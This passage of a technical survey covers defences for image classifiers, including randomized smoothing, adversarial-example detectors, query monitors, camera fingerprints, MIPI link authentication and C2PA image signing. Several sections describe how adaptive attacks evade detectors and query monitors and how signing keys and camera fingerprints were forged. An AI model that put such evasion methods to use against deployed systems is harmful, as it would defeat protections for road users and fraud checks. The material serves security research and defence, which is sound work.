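Later work has improved some of the certificates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, raised the share of ImageNet photographs certified at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. Sun and colleagues let a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image, and compared this with fixed levels:

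| Noise on ImageNet | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

With σ = 0.5, the certificates stop before radius 2.0 because Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and even a unanimous vote among that many copies gives a certified radius of only about 1.6. Choosing the noise level for each image gives one system that works at every radius in the table, but the simpler fixed level did slightly better at radii up to 1.5. The extra network also raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds.

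Faster methods may give up part of the proof. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices by replacing the thousands of runs with a single run and a formula for how the noise would affect the scores. The formula treats most of the network as linear around the image, an approximation meant for small changes. But noise with σ = 0.25 is large, with an L2 norm of about 97 on a 224 × 224 image, and real networks are known to violate the approximation. The certificates depend on it, so they cannot be fairly ranked against those in the table.

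### What an input-only attacker can still do

As *RRISE* (2026) notes, the guarantee holds for any perturbation within the radius, whatever its source. The attacker may have computed the change from the weights, transferred it from another model or found it with a million queries. The defender can therefore publish everything about the system except the random numbers, which have to be fresh each time because an attacker who could predict the noise could look for a change that alters the result of that particular vote.

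The defender also doesn't need the original image. If the system certifies the image it received out to a radius of 1.16, every image within that distance gets the same label, including the original if the attacker moved it by less than that. This could be useful to the insurer in the billing fraud, because a borderline retinal photograph gets a divided vote and a small radius, and the insurer can then send it to a doctor. Two minutes of computing per claim would be practical.

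But a large radius doesn't show that an image is authentic. A clinic that makes a bigger change can push the photograph well into the region for "diseased", where the vote is nearly unanimous and the certificate is for the wrong label. The clinic doesn't have to stay within the radius, and many published attacks go well beyond it. The smallest changes that fooled a network on photographs of vegetable seeds had norms of about 0.6 to 1.8, depending on resolution, while a transfer attack that changes every value by 16 levels has a norm of about 24.

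Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just within the radius can still split the vote so evenly that the system keeps declining to answer. At a crossing, the safe response is to treat "no answer" as "someone waiting", and the attacker can then only delay the cars.

The protection also depends on where the attacker has access. The certificate applies to the image at the point where the system adds the noise, usually after resizing. With area averaging, a radius of 1.16 on the small image covers any change with a norm below about 18 to a 4000 × 3000 photograph, because averaging shrinks the change. With nearest-neighbour resizing, it covers only changes with a norm below 1.16, and hiding a different picture in the surviving pixels takes a far larger change. The guarantee applies to a device on the camera cable, because the device acts before the system adds the noise. It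 does not apply to an intruder on the computer who can edit the noisy copies or the vote count.

Neither defence helps when the picture itself is false. If an attacker hid a waiting pedestrian by replacing a roadside camera's frame with yesterday's picture of the empty crossing, the classifier would label nearly every noisy copy "nobody waiting", and randomised smoothing would certify that wrong label with a large radius.

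## Detecting altered images and suspicious queries

If a vision system recognises a suspicious image, it can refuse to label it, raise an alarm or pass the image to a person. The system could look for statistical traces of a perturbation, signs that someone has edited the picture, and patterns of queries that suggest an attacker is building a perturbation.

### Statistical traces of a perturbation

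Filters that are too weak to stop an attack may still reveal it. In the method that Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) introduced in *Feature Squeezing*, the model labels each image twice, once as received and once after a simple filter. If p and q are the two lists of probabilities, the suspicion score is

|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

which runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the model at the crossing gives "nobody waiting" a probability of 0.95 for the frame it received and 0.20 for a blurred copy. With two labels, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Light blurring rarely changes the label of an ordinary photograph that much, so the system raises an alarm.

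Xu and colleagues used three filters and kept the highest of the three scores. They set the alarm threshold using only unaltered images, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of them. On ImageNet, the detector flagged 86% of the altered images that had fooled the model, with false alarms on 8.3% of unaltered ones. It detected only 43% of those made with the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, possibly because that method makes larger changes than the filters can undo.

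Those attacks were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about it needs an image that gets the same wrong label before and after filtering. Xu and colleagues tried such an attack on handwritten digits. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, but on only 1% within a common limit. However, they applied the limit by clipping the changes in finished attack images instead of searching for images within it, so the 1% probably understates the danger. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported getting past the detector with little visible change by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

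By then, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had defeated ten other detectors from seven papers. Their attacks treated the detector as one more thing to fool:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier term + detector term)

The classifier term falls as the model's output moves towards the attacker's label, and the detector term falls as the detector rates the image as more normal. The constant c sets the weight of these two terms relative to the size of the change.

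One of the ten detectors was a second neural network trained to tell altered digits from ordinary ones. It caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker accounted for it in computing the change. Evading it raised the average L2 norm of the change only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector measured how unusual an image's activations were in the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of the altered images as more typical than the originals.

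The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the classifier and checked whether the label stayed the same. It caught 60% of the images altered by an obvious first attack, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that worked across many random versions of the classifier, and 98% of their images evaded the detector. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see it.

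### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, a method that detects changes up to a given size can be turned into one that correctly labels images with changes up to half that size.

Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε around a photograph x. This means that it labels x correctly and that, for every image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels every image x̂ within ε/2 of x correctly, without rejecting any:

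1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but then

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

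so x′ is still inside the region where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector for changes of up to ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the halfway point is within ε/2 of both the original and the altered image. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it mislabels the altered image, the detector rejects that image. The detector also rejects unaltered photographs if the classifier isn't robust around them.

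Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within ε/2 would take far too long. Tramèr uses the result to check whether published claims are plausible. The results for a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% accuracy under attacks with an L2 norm of up to 2.9, which would mean that a slow classifier could reach 75% at 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30%. Feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied a classifier with 67% accuracy at a norm of 0.5, where the best had 54%. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art, though none of their designers had claimed this.

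The theorem doesn't prove that those 12 results were wrong. Unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier, which would make a good detector less surprising. Tramèr doubts this because training data seems to be the main limit on robust classifiers, and the construction needs no extra data. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector reached 37% against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, and a certified classifier reached 39% against changes of up to 4 levels.

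Letting a robust model reject images might double the change it can tolerate, but it won't help against a replaced frame. A detector that uses only the pixels has to accept yesterday's picture of the empty crossing, because it would have to accept the same picture if it were genuine. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches as researchers usually measure them, by the number of changed pixels in one connected area, because that measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality used above.

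### Traces of the camera and of editing

Every image sensor has slight manufacturing imperfections that, according to Martín-Rodríguez (2021), in *Testing Robustness of Camera Fingerprint (PRNU) Detectors*, leave a unique noise pattern in its pictures. Forensic examiners use this pattern, photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU, as a fingerprint. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) gives the usual model for each pixel:

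Y = (1 + K) · X + N

Here Y is the recorded value, X is the light from the scene, N is other noise, and K is how far the photodiode's sensitivity differs from the average. A photodiode with K = 0.01 records 202 where an average one records 200.

To estimate K, an examiner runs many pictures from the camera through a noise filter and subtracts each filtered picture from its original. Combining these remainders cancels most of the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern. The examiner then extracts the remainder from the suspect picture and measures its correlation with the pattern. Across 2.07 million pixels, chance typically produces a correlation of only about 0.0007, so even 0.01 is well above chance.

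*On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks* (2020) describes using the same comparison area by area to find forged regions. Small regions are harder to judge because chance alone typically produces a correlation of 0.008 in a block of 128 × 128 pixels, almost as much as the real fingerprint in this example. JPEG compression weakens the fingerprint by rounding away fine detail, and resizing weakens it by blending the values of neighbouring photodiodes.

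The fingerprint can expose video from another camera, but it does little against several attacks described earlier. Faint noise added on the camera cable leaves most of the fingerprint in place. A frame recorded yesterday by the same camera has the right fingerprint everywhere, and so does background copied from an earlier frame into the same position to hide a pedestrian.

An attacker who uses pictures from elsewhere can forge the fingerprint by collecting images from the victim's camera, estimating K as an examiner would, and adding it to the fake. According to *On the Reliability of the PNU*, a good estimate needs 300 or more images. A device on a camera cable receives 300 frames in ten seconds, although frames of an unchanging scene are less useful because scene detail remains in the average. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*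 (2026) presents an open toolkit for testing how well the camera check withstands such forgeries.

A defender who has the images the attacker used can apply the triangle test. The attacker's estimate of the camera's fingerprint, K, contains leftover noise from each of those images, so the forgery resembles them more than a genuine picture from the same camera would. The 2026 toolkit includes this test, but *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2017) had already weakened it by building the fingerprint block by block from random parts of the stolen images. Removing a fingerprint, for instance with a median filter, is simpler than forging one. Removal helps hide which camera took a picture, but the picture would then fail a check that requires a fingerprint.

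Phones complicate the check because they process pictures heavily and can add patterns, such as the diagonal artefacts in Samsung images. If many phones share a pattern, pictures from different phones can appear to come from the same one. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026) presents evidence that the fingerprints of individual phones survive this processing.

Tamper-detection models, which need no information about the camera, are neural networks trained on edited pictures in which the edited area is marked. They output a map of suspicious areas in a new picture. Clues include changes in noise, marks left by resizing, and areas with different JPEG compression histories. Saving the whole picture again at low quality can hide these differences. A perturbation spread evenly over the frame may leave no edited area to find, and three existing programs did about as well as guessing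 on the erased pedestrians. An attacker with a copy of the detection model can also optimise the perturbation to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors.

### Spotting an attack through its queries

An attacker who can only query a model usually submits thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each account's queries and banning accounts that send too many similar images. An attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. In later tests, the fastest attacks needed only a few accounts, and the slower ones needed about 20.

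Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed *Blacklight* to compare queries across all accounts. It relies on hashes, which are short numbers computed from data in such a way that any change to the data produces an unrelated number. For each query, the system

1. rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most faint changes disappear;
2. lays the pixel values out in one long row and computes a hash, using a secret value, for every run of 20 values (50 for larger images);
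3. keeps the 50 highest hashes;
4. rejects the query if more than half of them match those of any earlier query.

Blacklight hashes runs of pixels in each queried image. Changing a few pixels alters only the hashes of the runs that contain them, so similar images share most of their hashes. The system can look up matches without comparing the images, and the operator clears the stored hashes about once a day. In the original tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and none succeeded, even when the attacker kept querying after the first rejection.

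But attackers can use rejections to learn how much their queries must differ to get past the monitor. The method in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) first sends pairs of images to find the smallest difference that the monitor accepts, halving the search range each time. It then runs an ordinary query attack with steps of at least that size and replaces any rejected query with another drawn at random. The table shows the results against Blacklight, which had stopped the ordinary versions of all three attacks every time.

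| Attack | Attacker's goal | CIFAR-10: success (average queries) | ImageNet: success (average queries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | A chosen label | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | A chosen label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |

Against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, NES needs about 900 queries, so the monitor less than doubled the number of queries the attack needed. Lowering the similarity at which Blacklight rejects images raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary queries, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how well such monitors can detect attacks at a given rate of false alarms.

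Newer monitors look for patterns across many queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that links each query to the most similar earlier ones. The queries in an attack then form a tree, because the attacker tries many variations around one image, moves to a better one and repeats. Feng and colleagues' method had a success rate of 4.08% against this system, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The system raised false alarms on 0.04% of ordinary queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports stopping six adaptive attacks after about three queries on average. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) analyses how each query differs from the one before, instead of comparing only the images.

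Video causes a different problem because consecutive frames look alike even when nobody is attacking. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that Blacklight flagged 96% to 100% of harmless sequences of camera stills. They added a test of whether the model's scores follow a trend over time, since an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. In the same experiment, this removed all the false alarms on the stills while catching all the attacks. In live video, though, scores could also follow a trend when someone walks towards the crossing.

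Lee and colleagues' system also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, but the attack may not have been at full strength. In their tests on CIFAR-10, two versions of the attack never got past Blacklight, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same versions.

Query monitors can't stop an attacker who computes the perturbation elsewhere. In a transfer attack, the operator may receive only the finished image, which resembles no earlier query. A device that adds a universal perturbation to a camera's frames sends no extra queries. Chen and colleagues and Blacklight's designers all leave transfer attacks to other defences.

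An attacker may still query the target to train a substitute model, but can use ordinary, unrelated pictures. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied a similar problem, in which many accounts work together to copy a language model, and described monitoring as only a partial defence. A customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks much like a group copying it.

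### False alarms in a camera stream

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 2,592,000 frames a day. Suppose an attacker alters one frame in 100,000, or about 26 a day, and a detector catches 95% of altered frames with false alarms on 1% of the others. Each day, the operator gets

- about 25 true alarms (26 × 0.95);
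- about 25,900 false alarms (2,592,000 × 0.01).

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise false alarms on no more than about one in 105,000 unaltered frames. Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is useful for comparing detectors but far too high for this camera. At the 8.3% false-alarm rate it had on ImageNet, feature squeezing would produce about 216,000 false alarms a day.

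The same detector could work well for an insurer. If one claim in 1,000 contains an altered retinal photograph, then out of 100,000 claims the detector would flag 95 of the 100 altered ones and 999 genuine ones. A doctor who reviewed those 1,094 claims would find nearly all the fraud, provided the clinics hadn't designed their images to evade the detector.

The camera's operator can reduce false alarms, for example by having the system alert someone only when the detector flags at least five of the 30 frames in a second. If the detector's errors were independent from frame to frame, false alerts would occur about once a day. An attack that altered every frame for a second would almost certainly trigger an alert.

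In practice, errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next. In the worst case, the detector flags either all 30 frames in a second or none of them, and the operator still gets 864 false alerts a day. An attacker could also alter fewer than five frames in any second, but a traffic light that acts only after several consistent frames would probably not respond to such a brief change.

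Combining frames also helps only if the detector flags altered frames more often than ordinary ones. If an attacker designs a universal perturbation so that the detector flags only 1% of altered frames, the same rate as for ordinary frames, a thousand altered frames provide no more evidence than one.

### What the system should do after an alarm

The right response depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A website can reject a suspicious upload and ask for another picture, and an insurer can send the claim to a doctor. Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone could return to its base. At the crossing, the safe choice is again to assume that someone is waiting. But the 25,900 false alarms would come every 3.3 seconds on average, so if the system did this for every flagged frame, the cars would hardly move.

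An online service that immediately rejects a query also gives the attacker the information that Feng and colleagues' method needs. Li, Shan and colleagues considered returning misleading answers instead, but this takes more computing, and a false alarm would give an honest customer a wrong answer. They chose rejection because it does less harm to honest users than banning their accounts. The service could also record the alarm and act later, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it, but it would keep answering the attacker's queries until then.

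A moving car can't brake for every alarm or wait for a person to look at the frame. It could slow down slightly and give its other sensors more weight until the alarms stop. It should also save the frames from before and after the alarm for investigators.

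## Authenticating the camera and the image data

Authentication uses a secret key to check whether someone has altered a frame. The camera sends a message authentication code (MAC), or tag, with each frame, and the receiving computer checks it before passing the frame to the model. A matching tag shows that the bits are the ones the camera sent, so the protection doesn't depend on how easily a perturbation would fool the model. A detector has to judge from the pixels, so it makes mistakes that an attacker can design an image to exploit.

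### One protected frame

Suppose the camera at the pedestrian crossing authenticates its frames. The first two steps below happen when the system starts, and the rest happen for every frame:

1. The camera's sensor and the computer's processor identify each other. The processor sends a fresh random number, the sensor signs it with a private key that its manufacturer installed, and the processor checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. The sensor can test the processor in the same way.
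2. They agree on a session key K, a secret number that they use until the next restart. A device on the cable can relay their messages but can't work out K from them.
3. For each frame x, the sensor adds 1 to a counter n and computes a tag, t = MAC(K, n, x).
4. It sends the frame, the counter and the tag.
5. The processor computes the tag again from what it received and its own copy of K. It accepts the frame only if the two tags match and the counter is higher than that of the last accepted frame.

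An adapter that feeds fabricated video into the camera input fails at the first step because it has no private key.

A common MAC, AES-CMAC, cuts the data into blocks of 16 bytes and processes them in order:

cᵢ = AES_K(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is block i, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and AES_K is a standard cipher run with the key K. The last block gets one extra masking step, and its result is the tag.

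A raw frame of 1920 × 1080 values at 12 bits each fills 194,400 blocks of 128 bits. If a device on the cable raises one value from 2000 to 2001, it flips a single bit, and no person could see the change. But about half of the bits in the cipher's output for that block change. That output feeds into the next block, and the change carries through to the last one, so the correct tag for the altered frame has no visible relation to the old tag. Without K, and as long as the cipher is sound, the device can only guess the new tag, with a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the processor rejects the frame.

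The processor can detect a replayed frame by its counter, which rises by 2,592,000 a day at 30 frames a second. The processor has just accepted frame 5,000,000, and the device now sends yesterday's picture of the empty crossing, frame 2,408,001, with its original tag. The tag is valid, but the processor rejects the frame because the counter is too low. If the device changes the counter to 5,000,001, the tag no longer matches. If the system had restarted overnight, the old tag would fail because the session key would be different.

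The counter doesn't show when the sensor took a frame. A device that delayed each frame slightly more than the last could build up a lag of several seconds without skipping a number, so the processor also has to check arrival times against a clock. An attacker can still cut the cable, but the processor then detects that it has no usable picture.

### Why a checksum is not enough

Some camera links already carry a number for checking each frame. Image Sensors World's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Interface* (2021) describes an extension for car cameras with a frame counter and a 32-bit checksum (CRC-32). A random error has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the checksum unchanged.

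But CRC-32 uses no secret, so anyone who changes the frame can compute the right checksum for the new version. An attacker doesn't even have to process the whole frame again, because

CRC(x ⊕ d) = CRC(x) ⊕ CRC(d) ⊕ CRC(0)

where d marks the bits to flip and 0 is a frame of the same length containing only zeros. A device that always flips the same bits can compute the last two terms in advance.

A secret tag would be harder to forge than the checksum even if it were shortened to the same 32 bits. An attacker who guessed once per frame at 30 frames a second would need about four and a half years on average to guess correctly, and every wrong guess would raise an alarm.

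Together, the security tag and the checksum help distinguish tampering from transmission faults. *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements for Automotive and Other Embedded Applications* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2025) describes a sender that applies the tag first and then the checksum. If the checksum fails, the likely cause is electrical noise on the line. If the checksum is right but the tag is wrong, somebody has probably altered the data and recomputed the checksum. An attacker could leave the checksum wrong to make tampering look like a fault, so the system should also discard frames that fail the checksum.

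An intact frame never fails the tag check, so the check avoids false alarms, the main problem with detectors in a camera stream. Every alarm means that some bits changed or the equipment is faulty.

### The MIPI framework for camera links

The MIPI Alliance, the industry group that maintains the CSI-2 camera link, has written a set of specifications for this kind of protection. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* lists four:

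| Specification | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0 | Tags and optional encryption for image data |
| Camera Security 1.0 | Identifying components and setting up session keys |
| Camera Security Profiles 1.0 | Common settings, so that parts from different makers work together |
| Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) 1.0 | Tags and optional encryption for commands to the sensor |

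The framework uses SPDM, an existing protocol that also secures computer equipment in data centres, for identification and session keys. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* contrasts this approach with MACsec, which protects each network link separately. In a car, camera data may pass through several bridge chips, and with MACsec a tampered bridge could alter the frame between two protected links. MIPI's tag stays with the data from the sensor chip to the processor chip.

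MIPI offers designers two modes. The simpler one uses AES-CMAC and doesn't encrypt, so someone who taps the cable can watch the video but can't change it unnoticed. It is meant for sensors that send less than about 2 gigabits a second. The 1920 × 1080 camera in the example sends 0.75, while a camera with four times as many pixels would send about 3. The second mode, meant for faster sensors, computes tags with AES-GMAC, which suits dedicated hardware, and can also encrypt the picture with AES-CTR.

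Encryption alone would not stop tampering. AES-CTR combines the picture bit by bit with a secret stream of bits, so an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted picture. The attacker can therefore damage the picture without seeing it, and only the authentication tag reveals the change.

The framework also lets designers protect only part of each frame, or none of it, and change the setting from one frame to the next. Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who co-chair MIPI's security group, justify this by the limits on bandwidth, power and heat in a car. Bandwidth seems the weakest reason, because a 16-byte tag for every row of the example camera's frame adds about 0.6% to the data, and one tag for the whole frame adds almost nothing. Heat is more plausible, because running every protected byte through the cipher warms the sensor, and a warmer sensor produces noisier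 pictures.

Partial protection weakens the defence against perturbations in particular. In the linear example, protecting half the pixel values would only halve the attacker's effect on the score, from 4.7 to 2.35. A manufacturer's claim to use the framework therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states how much of the frame it protects.

If the sensor sends only one tag per frame, the processor can't confirm any of the picture until the last row has arrived. It can wait, or start analysing the frame and discard the result if the tag is wrong. With more frequent tags, it can detect a change sooner.

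The control-channel specification, CCISE, came out in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. It closes a gap left by tags on the image data. An attacker who can send commands to the sensor could order a very short exposure at dusk, and the sensor would put a valid tag on a nearly black frame.

The MIPI Alliance planned version 1.1 of two of the specifications for mid-2026 and CSE 2.1 for later in the year. The updates would halve the number of handshake operations so that cameras start faster, which is useful for a reversing camera. No public announcement seems to confirm that any of them has been released, and MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists version 2.0, from April 2024, as current. Only members can read the full texts, which makes it hard for outside researchers to check them for mistakes.

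There is little evidence that the framework is in use. Neustadter and Kalra (2026), in *Securing Camera Data*, describe ready-made circuit designs for CSE 2.0 that their company, Synopsys, sells to chipmakers. The designs can handle up to 16 separate security configurations on one chip, enough for a car with many cameras, but the article names no sensor or vehicle that contains them. The framework also covers only CSI-2 links, so it would not protect the USB cable that Wu and colleagues tapped.

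### Signatures that anyone can check

A shared key suits a camera and a computer in the same car, but it is poorly suited to a photograph that a newspaper or an insurer will check months later, because anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. With a digital signature, the camera signs the image with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key without being able to forge one.

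The main standard for signing pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A C2PA signature covers a record, called a manifest, that can include the device, the time and the editing history. The manifest also contains a hash of the image. To check a picture, a program recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and verifies the signature and the signer's certificate.

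Camera makers sell image authentication systems. Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations in May 2026, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, for two camera models. Sony charges photographers $24.99 a year for a signing licence under its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which covers still images but not video as of December 2026.

### Signing whatever arrives

In *Signing Right Away*, Jang argues that a C2PA signature made by ordinary software doesn't prove that the pixels came from the camera, a problem Jang calls "garbage in, gospel out". The software signs whatever pixels the operating system gives it and can't tell whether the camera produced them. If an attacker feeds in a generated video through an adapter, the phone's own signing app will produce a valid signature for it.

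Jang proposes combining the two kinds of protection. The sensor sends encrypted frames with tags and counters, much as in the MIPI framework, to a trusted execution environment. Hardware isolates this part of the processor from the main operating system, so malicious apps and even a compromised operating system can't read its memory. Inside it, the phone decrypts and checks each frame, converts it to JPEG, and signs the file with a key that never leaves the environment. The operating system receives only the signed file, whose manifest also records that the sensor passed the identity check.

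The argument about software signing is convincing because it follows from what the program can observe, but the complete design is untested. Jang built a prototype from a Sony sensor, a small reprogrammable chip and a Raspberry Pi, and it computed a tag for the camera data. Jang plans to add signing inside a trusted environment later, and points out that the company Truepic has already built a similar system on Qualcomm's phone chips.

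The prototype needed about ten million clock cycles to compute the tag for one frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels. At 30 frames a second, the chip would have needed to run at 300 MHz or more, which was too fast for this design. Jang concludes that real-time protection isn't feasible on general-purpose reprogrammable chips and requires dedicated circuits, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. If each pixel took 10 bits, the frame had about 185,000 blocks, and the prototype spent some 54 cycles on each. A circuit that completes one of the cipher's ten rounds per cycle would need about 11 cycles per block, so it could process 30 frames a second at roughly 60 MHz. Dedicated circuits would still use less power, which matters inside a sensor.

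### Forgeries from real cameras

Canon and Nikon both sold signing systems long before C2PA, and both systems failed because ElcomSoft, a Russian forensics company, extracted the signing keys. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (November 2010) reported that the company had used keys from Canon cameras to sign altered pictures, which Canon's own checking software accepted as originals. Five months later, ElcomSoft (2011) did the same with Nikon's system and listed nine affected models. ElcomSoft sells forensic tools and benefits from such publicity, but it published the forged pictures, so anyone with the manufacturers' software could test the claim.

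IPA, the Japanese agency that certifies IT products, granted Canon's system a security certificate in August 2007 and revoked it on 1 July 2011 (IPA, *EOS Original Data Security System*). The certificate was at the second-lowest of seven assurance levels.

A camera that signs pictures has to contain the signing key, and its owner can spend months taking the camera apart. Jang cites these cases as a reason to keep keys in isolated hardware. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, mentions an older idea for coping with a stolen key, which is to link the signed records with a chain of hashes.

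Nikon's next attempt failed even though nobody stole a key. In August 2025, Nikon released software that added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera (Nikon, 2025). Within days, a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one picture, could be used to sign pictures the camera had not taken. Horshack later generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format using a second camera that had no signing certificate, and had the first camera sign it through the multiple-exposure mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the signed result was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

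Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that pictures signed with them could no longer serve as proof of origin. This was the right decision, but it also left every genuine photograph signed in that period without that proof, because a checker can't tell genuine signatures from forged ones.

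Revocation also worked only partly. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The common checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting, so they continued to accept the pug image. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic. In August 2026, a year after the launch, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported that the signing service was still disabled.

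Better key storage would not have prevented this, because the camera's signing step accepted image data from a source other than the sensor. Jang raises the same objection to software signing. A trusted execution environment would have the same flaw if it allowed a stored file into the picture before signing. It could avoid this by signing only frames whose sensor tags it had just checked, or by recording in the manifest that the picture includes an older file.

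### Edits that break a signature

Ordinary processing also changes an image's bits, so a hash check fails after a crop, a resize or a second JPEG compression just as it does after a malicious perturbation. A more tolerant fingerprint would not solve this problem, because recompressing a photograph can change pixel values by several levels, and a fingerprint that ignored changes of that size would also ignore many adversarial perturbations.

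In a car, the processor avoids this problem by checking the raw data against the sensor's tag before it runs the usual camera processing. The processed image no longer matches the tag, so from then on the car relies on the processing chip being sound.

Many more people and programs handle photographs. Under C2PA, each compliant program that edits a picture adds its own signed entry to the record. Sony's system lets photographers retouch pictures in such programs without losing the authenticity information, and they can prove how they edited a picture without publishing the original. But each program that adds an entry signs pixels on an ordinary computer, so anyone checking the final picture has to trust those programs as well as the camera.

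A screenshot or a conversion to another format usually breaks the link to the record. Jang suggests adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels that may survive such changes. The watermark could help someone trace the original, but it doesn't show that the rest of the picture is intact. Jang doesn't count watermarking as a security feature.

### Tests for injected video

A remote identity check usually has to accept video from whatever phone or laptop the customer owns. Few of these devices can prove that their video came from a real camera, so the services that run the checks look for signs of injected video. Standards bodies have begun to define how to test these services.

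CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification, defines an injection attack as replacing the capture device's sample before the system extracts features from it. The replacement may be a modified version of the original, so the definition covers a face image with added noise as well as a deepfake. Holding a mask up to the camera is instead a presentation attack, which older standards cover.

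The specification separates the method of injection, such as a software camera, from the injected material, such as a face-swap video. A service might defend against the method by checking whether the phone is running modified software, and against the material with a deepfake detector. Testers try various combinations of method and material, and rate each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it required. They also measure how often the system wrongly rejects genuine users. A pass means that the system withstood the attacks the laboratory tried, at a stated level of effort. This is a much weaker guarantee than a tag provides. The specification does not cover the testing of cryptographic protections.

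iBeta, an American laboratory, began offering tests against the European specification in June 2026 (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026). ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, already requires evidence of such testing, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

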